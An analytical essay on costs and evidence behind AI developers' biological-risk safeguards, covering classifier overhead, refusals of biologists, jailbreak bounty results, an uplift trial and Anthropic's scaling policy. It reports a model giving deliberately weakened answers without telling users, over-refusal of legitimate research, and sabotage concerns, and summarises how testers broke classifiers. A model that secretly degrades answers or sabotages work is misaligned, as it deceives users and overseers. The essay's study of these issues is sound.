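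The refusal figure is uncertain because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the increase was not statistically significant.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a design that needs much less computing. A small program called a linear probe screens every exchange using numbers that Claude already produces internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the probe doesn't refuse exchanges itself. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on 1 January 2026, the whole system flagged one in 2,000 queries (0.05%) for refusal.

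In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues report that the new classifiers add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. They also report that the new classifiers use 3.5% as much computation as the older ones. The older ones added 23.7%, so this works out to about 0.8%, fairly close to the first figure.

The new system cut refusals by about a third, not by the 87% that Anthropic advertised. Anthropic's figure compares refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries. Two intermediate versions refused slightly fewer queries than the final one. The main improvement is that the new system needs less computing, which lowers the cost of safeguards in the decision model and strengthens the case for precaution.

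### Who gets blocked

The average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread among users. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens, while a virologist might trigger the classifier every day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Biologists fared much worse with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The company deliberately launched it with safeguards that redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So safeguards can also cause delay, which Anthropic avoided by launching with cruder ones that inconvenienced biologists.

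In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

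Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, so this measure was not purely precautionary. But if a developer only assumed the same about another model and used the same classifiers, biologists would lose just as much, possibly to prevent a danger that did not exist.

Fable 5's safeguards burdened other users too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also limited the model's help with some AI research, and that Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who isn't told may rely on the weakened answer instead of trying another tool, as they could after a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that everyone who used Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and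 answers for 30 days. Outside testers using Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them.

### Schemes for trusted users

Developers try to spare legitimate researchers from the safeguards by vetting them. In May 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions from some ASL-3 classifiers to organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy, and it could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

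By September 2026 this had become a separate product line. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can also apply for advanced cyber functions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

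The restrictions came before the programmes that give biologists access. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists in August 2026, it still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, but had enrolled only the first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

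OpenAI, which has a similar arrangement, acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations fuller use of OpenAI's main models, but those that need its most capable biology model must apply separately.

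These schemes suit a pharmaceutical company better than a student or a very small laboratory. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher complained that the coding agent Codex had stopped partway through an overnight job before a deadline. The researcher had reported much the same problem about a year earlier. One complaint can't show how common this is, but the researcher had to apply for relief and had not done so when the work stopped.

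### Security and staff time

In its ASL-3 rules, Anthropic expected that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including people in related roles. This counts all security staff, many of whom the company would have needed anyway to protect its trade secrets and customers' data, so the share added for ASL-3 was smaller.

Other employees also lost some time. Access to the weights required a second person's approval, some code changes needed more reviews, and staff computers blocked software the company had not approved. Anthropic used Claude to speed up routine code reviews, partly to keep these rules from slowing its engineers.

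In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to apply ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its policy, was less sure that the work had been worth it. He published his own account the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Karnofsky said that the jailbreak defences had involved many people. Different teams had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep the products running smoothly as the classifiers changed, deal with annoyed customers and decide who should get an exemption. They also had to make sure that other companies offering Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic had become more resistant to jailbreaks than it would have been without its policy, but was "pretty uncertain" that the improvement justified all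 the effort.

He had a similar worry about security. He thought limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems had been a reasonable bet, but feared the company had neglected less glamorous improvements that would protect it against more kinds of attack.

Both judgements can be right. Anthropic could afford the safeguards, but the people who built them could have worked on something else. Diverting engineers this way would be harder for a smaller developer, which has fewer of them.

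### The price of full elicitation

The resources needed for full elicitation are harder to estimate, because developers tend to describe the work without saying how much time or money it took. Anthropic's planning trial for the Claude 4 models took no more than 60 days of participants' time, plus recruitment and grading, and the specialists who questioned Opus 4 spent two or three days each.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss required more work. It assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but we can't infer OpenAI's own spending from that figure. OpenAI set a limit of 14 business days for METR's suggestions, which suggests that time may have been scarcer than money.

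Laboratory trials are slower still. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. A developer that had held back its model until it had an answer would still have been waiting after nine months. The wait can be much shorter in cybersecurity, as it was for Astra.

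An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on running a model, and a thorough elicitation study costs $5 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Classifiers at the 2025 overhead of 23.7% | $237 million a year |
| Classifiers at the 2026 overhead of 1% | $10 million a year |
| Elicitation study | $5 million per model |

On these numbers, the study would have cost very little compared with the first classifiers, and it costs about as much as six months of the latest ones. So computing costs alone are no longer a strong reason to test first. The bigger drawbacks of elicitation are probably the expert time it takes and the delay it causes, and extra money can't much shorten an experiment in which novices must learn laboratory work.

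A developer will often pay for some testing and some safeguards, whichever course it chooses. If it studies the model first and finds it dangerous, it still has to build the safeguards. If it adopts the safeguards as a precaution instead, it still has to test whether the model has crossed the next threshold, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

Upper-bound elicitation also creates a version of the model trained for the dangerous task. The developer has to protect that version from theft at least as well as it would protect the original if the original had crossed the threshold. A developer testing whether its model needs ASL-3 security should therefore already have security close to that level, so a reassuring result saves less than it seems to.

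The developer can reduce this risk by giving very few people access and deleting the trained version after the tests. Precaution carries a similar but smaller risk. Sharma and colleagues used a model that didn't refuse harmful requests to write questions and answers for training their classifiers, so Anthropic had to protect both the model and its output. But nobody had trained that model specifically to help with weapons, so its theft would probably do less damage.

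### Who pays

The developer pays for a test once per model, or a few times if better methods appear. For as long as safeguards run, users face refusals, lose privacy and pay any computing costs that the company passes on to them, and a few users are affected far more than the rest.

This can lead a developer to underestimate the harm precaution does. A company loses little revenue if it refuses one query in 2,000, but society may lose much more if those queries come from people developing vaccines. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to apply safeguards too readily and refine them too slowly. Competition partly corrects this, because researchers can switch to a model that answers their queries, but that model may also have weaker protection against attackers.

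### How often people have broken the classifiers

All of this spending is wasted if attackers can easily get round the safeguards. Anthropic has tested its classifiers mainly by paying people to find universal jailbreaks, though the definition of one varies slightly between tests. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In the table, a strategy is universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

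| System | Effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No figure | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | No figure | 1, plus a borderline case |
| Older design | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 queries | 5 | 0 in the bounty |
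| Latest version, with the probe | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 | 0 |

The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks refused too many harmless queries to be practical. Sharma and colleagues measured the 23.7% overhead on a later version, which they tested only against machine-generated attacks. The share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, but that didn't show how well the later version would withstand attacks by inventive people.

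Anthropic's public demonstration gave a better idea of whether the classifiers hold. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. They had some advantages over a real attacker, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the contest. By the time it released Opus 4 that May, its next bounty had also produced a universal jailbreak. Perrigo reported that Anthropic had fixed it and paid the finder $25,000.

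The latest version has the best record, but the evidence that it is stronger is based on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. If it were no better than the older design, testers would have expected to find between three and four in 198,000 queries. Assuming the queries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

A more serious reason for doubt is that expert testers working outside the bounty for the two-stage version found a universal jailbreak, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, although nobody in the bounty did. Cunningham and colleagues tested the latest version with the same bounty method, so its clean result is good evidence that it resists ordinary participants, but weaker evidence that it would resist a skilled team with more resources.

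### What that means for a real attacker

A skilled person could break these systems within days. The testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each. The one high-risk vulnerability in the latest version took 30 hours. Most novices could not do this, but they could copy a published method.

Account bans and quick fixes make a jailbreak less useful than these times suggest, since an attacker would need help for much longer. A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only somewhat reassuring, because the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggested that attackers could find others that impair the model less.

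The safeguards on Fable 5 failed in June 2026, though in cybersecurity, not biology. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Amazon researchers got past them and used the model to identify software flaws. The US Commerce Department then directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the restrictions. The company said a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

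As that episode showed, a developer that justifies a release by its safeguards may have to withdraw the product when someone defeats them, even from customers who did nothing wrong. Overhead and refusal rates don't measure that loss.

Evidence from actual misuse is mixed. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes cases from a misuse report that Anthropic published in September. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that helped people in restricted regions reach Claude. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

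In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, but weaker models still helped with planning, analysis and writing. Anthropic considered the work dual-use and did not claim that the researcher meant harm.

In both cases the safeguards worked at least partly as designed, but the user still got help or could look for it elsewhere. One company's precautions therefore help most when its model is clearly better than the alternatives. If an attacker can get equally good answers from a less protected model, stricter safeguards mainly inconvenience legitimate users.

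### What ASL-3 does not try to stop

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its ASL-3 deployment measures did not aim to prevent misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or withhold easily found facts. Karnofsky questioned this narrow focus, asking whether very strong protection on a few topics was better than moderate protection on many.

The security measures do not have to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. When Anthropic narrowed the standard that month, it also dropped the requirement to stop employees who could get access to systems that handle the weights.

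The policy excluded those outside attackers from its scope because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them. For Opus 4, this testing was for CBRN-4, so the ASL-3 safeguards were adequate only if those tests were accurate.

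## What each course reveals about the model

When a developer applies safeguards as a precaution, outsiders learn that the developer could not rule out the danger, but not how likely the danger is or how far the model is from the threshold. Anthropic would have given Claude Opus 4 the same label whether the model was close to being able to help a novice build a weapon or the tests had become too easy for it. Readers learned much more from the test results that Anthropic published with the label.

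The precaution also produced evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic wrote a report to show its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the report, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that collecting the information in one place helped the company see where its safeguards were weakest. When staff later considered changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. But a reader of such a report learns little about how dangerous the model would be without the safeguards.

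### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" because its models passed most of the quick tests but had not been shown to be dangerous. Epoch AI had already noted in June 2025 that high scores on such tests are very hard to interpret, although low scores are reassuring.

This ambiguity is why Anthropic had only a "weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can build classifiers because it is unsure about its own model, but a rival or government facing similar costs will want stronger evidence of danger than one company's uncertainty.

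Karnofsky had imagined a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, so he concluded that he had been wrong. He thought a company may become unable to show that risks are low long before it can convince others that they are high. If it slowed down alone in the meantime, he expected most people to think it was raising a false alarm.

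Anthropic and Karnofsky made these arguments while defending a policy that no longer implied the company would pause on its own, so they had a reason to stress how little the evidence could prove. Epoch AI, which had no such policy to defend, was similarly unsure what the tests meant. Stronger evidence might still not have been enough, since Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.

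### How well the tests measure the danger

Outsiders were asking for better tests before Opus 4. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI could increase physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

When Epoch AI reviewed eight developers six months later, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were already close to the maximum score on most of the publicly described sets. Epoch AI found no information about biology testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

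Comparing companies was also hard because each ran its private tests mainly on its own models. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of how much a model helps people plan an attack. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because its model was more dangerous or because it had tested more carefully.

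Epoch AI thought that developers would probably need physical trials to find out how much hands-on skill matters, but warned that these could mislead too. A trial could overstate the danger if the task were too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the danger if it were too short or the participants were less determined than a real attacker.

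### A trial in a physical laboratory

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. All participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory work, and had to choose their own methods and materials.

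The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks of the trial. All the models ran without safety classifiers, which were the main deployment safeguard for Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 a month earlier.

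| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, with one fewer person finishing it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

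Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at 85.5%.

The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This suggests the models helped people get started and make progress, even if few finished. However, the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial because the planned comparison had so little statistical power. Its result therefore deserves less weight than a planned one would.

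### What the trial says about the 2025 precautions

A critic of ASL-3 could point out that the top of the interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8-times uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Anthropic derived the 2.8 figure by thinking about real-world trials, so comparing it with a laboratory result is fairer than comparing it with scores for written plans. But the margin is small and depends on the combined analysis. Active Site also provided the laboratory and materials, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

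Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants made limited use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice with language models might have benefited more. But those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not help.

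Anthropic also had to decide in May 2025, without these results. The forecasters in the companion survey expected language models to more than double the completion rate, which suggests informed people considered substantial uplift plausible. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. When the paper appeared in February 2026, even the newest models in the trial were about six months old, so it couldn't settle whether their successors needed safeguards.

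It is unclear whether this was the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic and several other developers, but they do not say it was Anthropic's trial. In an essay published six days after the date on their paper, Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's randomised trial as forthcoming.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the results surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged once respondents had seen the results and one another's predictions, though some of that convergence may have come from seeing the predictions. Still,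 unlike an assumption about the model, a published measurement gives people who disagree evidence for revising their estimates.

### Why newer models might give different results

Language models helped novices much more on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The groups were small, with only ten people doing the written and multiple-choice problems.

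The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Upper-bound elicitation measures the most a model can do, while an uplift trial measures how much people with a given level of skill can get from it. A developer that has only the model's best score may overestimate how much a novice would benefit today, and one that has only the results of a novice trial may underestimate what people could do after more practice or with better tools.

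*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the laboratory trial, suggests that the models were also part of the problem. For the analysis, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

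The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces and went on to use those. Only 29 used both a correct combination and a workable method in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded at the task. This raises the estimated success rate for the practical step from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The second figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work.

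Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and better advice would not remove every practical obstacle.

Experts also disagree about how large those practical obstacles are. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the trial's researchers had expected to be harder. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

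A new trial would be harder to organise than to fund. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, METR reported, but took four people more than a year to set up, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposed running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests still gave sensible results. He thought this would work only if a developer could tighten safeguards after release, so it would not suit a company that had already published its model's weights.

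New funding may help. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the United Kingdom had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the lab runs uplift trials, two of the companies whose models it tests will be among its largest funders.

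### Whether developers stop testing

In biology, developers that assume their models have crossed the lower threshold have kept testing for the higher one. They have stopped investigating the lower threshold to some extent, perhaps because they saw little reason to continue once they assumed the model was dangerous.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists questioning by experts, two human uplift trials, and automated tests relevant to both CB-1 and CB-2. According to *Section 2* of an unofficial digest of the card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so such trials may not reliably measure small differences between models.

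Mythos Preview also scored 81% and 94% on the long virology tasks, both above the 80% at which Anthropic had once said it would rule CBRN-3 in. These scores add to the evidence that the company's newer models are more capable than Opus 4, though Anthropic no longer needs to decide whether a model has crossed the lower threshold before applying its safeguards.

The participants in these trials also differed from the people the lower threshold concerns, who have only basic training. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, describes the participants as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. In a separate trial about a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

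| Question | What happened after the precaution |
|---|---|
| Could the model help experts or create novel threats? | Anthropic and OpenAI continued testing, and OpenAI added new tests |
| Could it help novices? | Automated tests continued, but Anthropic's trials for Mythos Preview used PhD-level biologists |
| Did the first model cross the lower threshold? | Anthropic published no final determination for Opus 4 before replacing the threshold |
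| How capable are smaller models? | Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated tests in biology and chemistry |

In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had stopped testing once it assumed a model had crossed the lower threshold, it would have had little basis for noticing that a model was approaching the next one.

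In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers noted that Anthropic's assessment concentrated on CB-2 because the company already assumed the model had crossed CB-1. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of had first appeared in May 2026, in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent assessments of the risk.

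The move from novices to experts may be an improvement. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more for the most extreme risks and will appear earlier. But to decide whether the safeguards for CB-1 are too strict or too weak, Anthropic still needs to know how much its models help novices.

OpenAI has also taken laboratory measurements since it began treating models as High in biology. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* examined whether a model could improve Gibson assembly, a standard method of joining pieces of DNA. The reaction has well-defined ingredients and a clear measure of success, so it is a good test of whether a model can improve a technique. It is much less useful for judging whether a novice could learn to carry the technique out.

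### What real use can and cannot show

Once a protected model is in use, its developer can learn from what people ask it. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reported that the biological misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories, according to *New York Times*, Enikos' Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis.

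A trial with recruited volunteers could not have revealed this. The finding also suggests that the company should worry about professionals as well as the novices covered by CB-1. But professionals may be easier to spot because they ask detailed technical questions over a long period, so the cases a developer catches may not represent everyone who tries.

Monitoring can't show how much the model helps, because it has no comparison group and the developer rarely learns what a user later did in the laboratory or whether other sources would have worked as well. If a classifier blocks an answer, nobody finds out whether it would have been useful. A developer that sees few suspicious requests may have few dangerous users, or may have users who hide their purpose or have moved to another company's model.

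According to Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that models such as Claude had so far made a "relatively limited" net difference to biological risk. He thought this could change as developers improve models designed for biological research. A company that monitors only its own chatbot would learn little about how people use those models.

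## What each course encourages for later models

A developer can reuse the safeguards it builds for one model on the next. Anthropic was still releasing models with ASL-3 protections in September 2026, sixteen months after it first applied them to Claude Opus 4. By then it had also promised, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), to maintain or improve these protections for any model that could help novices make known weapons, whatever its competitors did.

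In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky explains why he thinks people at Anthropic built these safeguards. He had hoped that safety policies would act as "forcing functions", public goals that get a company to do difficult work sooner than it otherwise would. In his experience this works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, just as he runs five kilometres faster when chasing his own record than when chasing the world record. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be an ambitious but achievable goal. Staff knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to it, so any decision that put it at risk met opposition and might go to senior management. Karnofsky believes this had more effect than the threat of having to stop training new models.

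Safeguards that one company has already built may also help regulators. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require a practice that developers already follow than one that nobody has tried, although he knew of no law that came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

Measuring a model's upper bound also produces tests that developers can reuse on later models. OpenAI used its test of errors in unpublished laboratory protocols for both gpt-oss and Astra. But tests become less useful as models improve. Astra scored above the expert mark, so the test will be less useful for ruling out danger in its successors. Developers can, by contrast, keep improving a classifier for as long as they use it.

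### When the next safeguards are out of reach

Once a developer assumes that a model has crossed one threshold, the next one becomes more important. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to rule out both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set AI R&D-5 at two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold.

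AI R&D-5 required security that could stop states from stealing the weights, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 as well. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought in February 2026 that there was a reasonable probability its models would cross these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such strong security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security as currently impossible.

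The goal was too distant to create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Karnofsky felt the company could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve its security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the requirement soon.

He also thought the requirement put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's assessment of its models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and which he expected to bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

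Karnofsky had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults, but his account of the pressure is fairly credible because he had worked closely on these assessments and such an admission from a senior employee is awkward for a company. His view that the pressure led to no unreasonable calls is less reliable, because people under pressure may not notice how it affects their judgement.

A rule that treats uncertain models as dangerous can make this pressure worse, because a developer that admits uncertainty must apply the same safeguards as one that admits danger. Because Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, it could easily say that it didn't know whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. If the safeguards for a threshold would stop a developer's work, the developer has a strong reason to claim more confidence than its tests support. In the decision model, assuming the worst was a bad choice when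 safeguards were very expensive, and a company in that position will look hard for evidence that its model is below the threshold.

Developers sometimes accept disruptive safeguards, as OpenAI did when it designated Astra as Critical. But OpenAI had direct demonstrations of the dangerous ability, and the safeguards were possible to implement.

### A narrower security standard before Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still had to guard against theft by its other employees.

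Anthropic explained that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds, the main concern was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

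Critics suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard and had lowered it to comply. They also thought the change might be larger than it looked, because the exclusion would cover much of the company if most technical staff could request access to the relevant systems. Criminals often break into organisations by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its insiders may not be able to stop outside hackers either. ASL-3 security also had to be sufficient for every model up to the ASL-4 thresholds, by which point the weights would be much more valuable to a thief.

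The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic had broken its own rule. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and Anthropic may have used them.

Karnofsky's later account partly supports both sides. Staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He called this lower standard achievable but "not very ambitious". Version 2.2 therefore brought the written rule closer to what the company could do. That was a reasonable correction if the old rule was unrealistic, but it was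 also what the critics were complaining about.

A similar dispute arose over ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, the original commitment also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4, and the current policy did not have them.

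Anthropic had disclosed this change, though not prominently. In the change log for version 2.1, which took effect seven weeks before the release, the company said it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into separate levels. It also promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its main updates page, Anthropic mentioned this promise in the entry for version 2.1 but left out the commitment it had dropped.

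Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and readers could have judged that claim more easily if the company had published the warning signs beforehand, as it had once promised.

### Sabotage reports for a threshold that was hard to rule out

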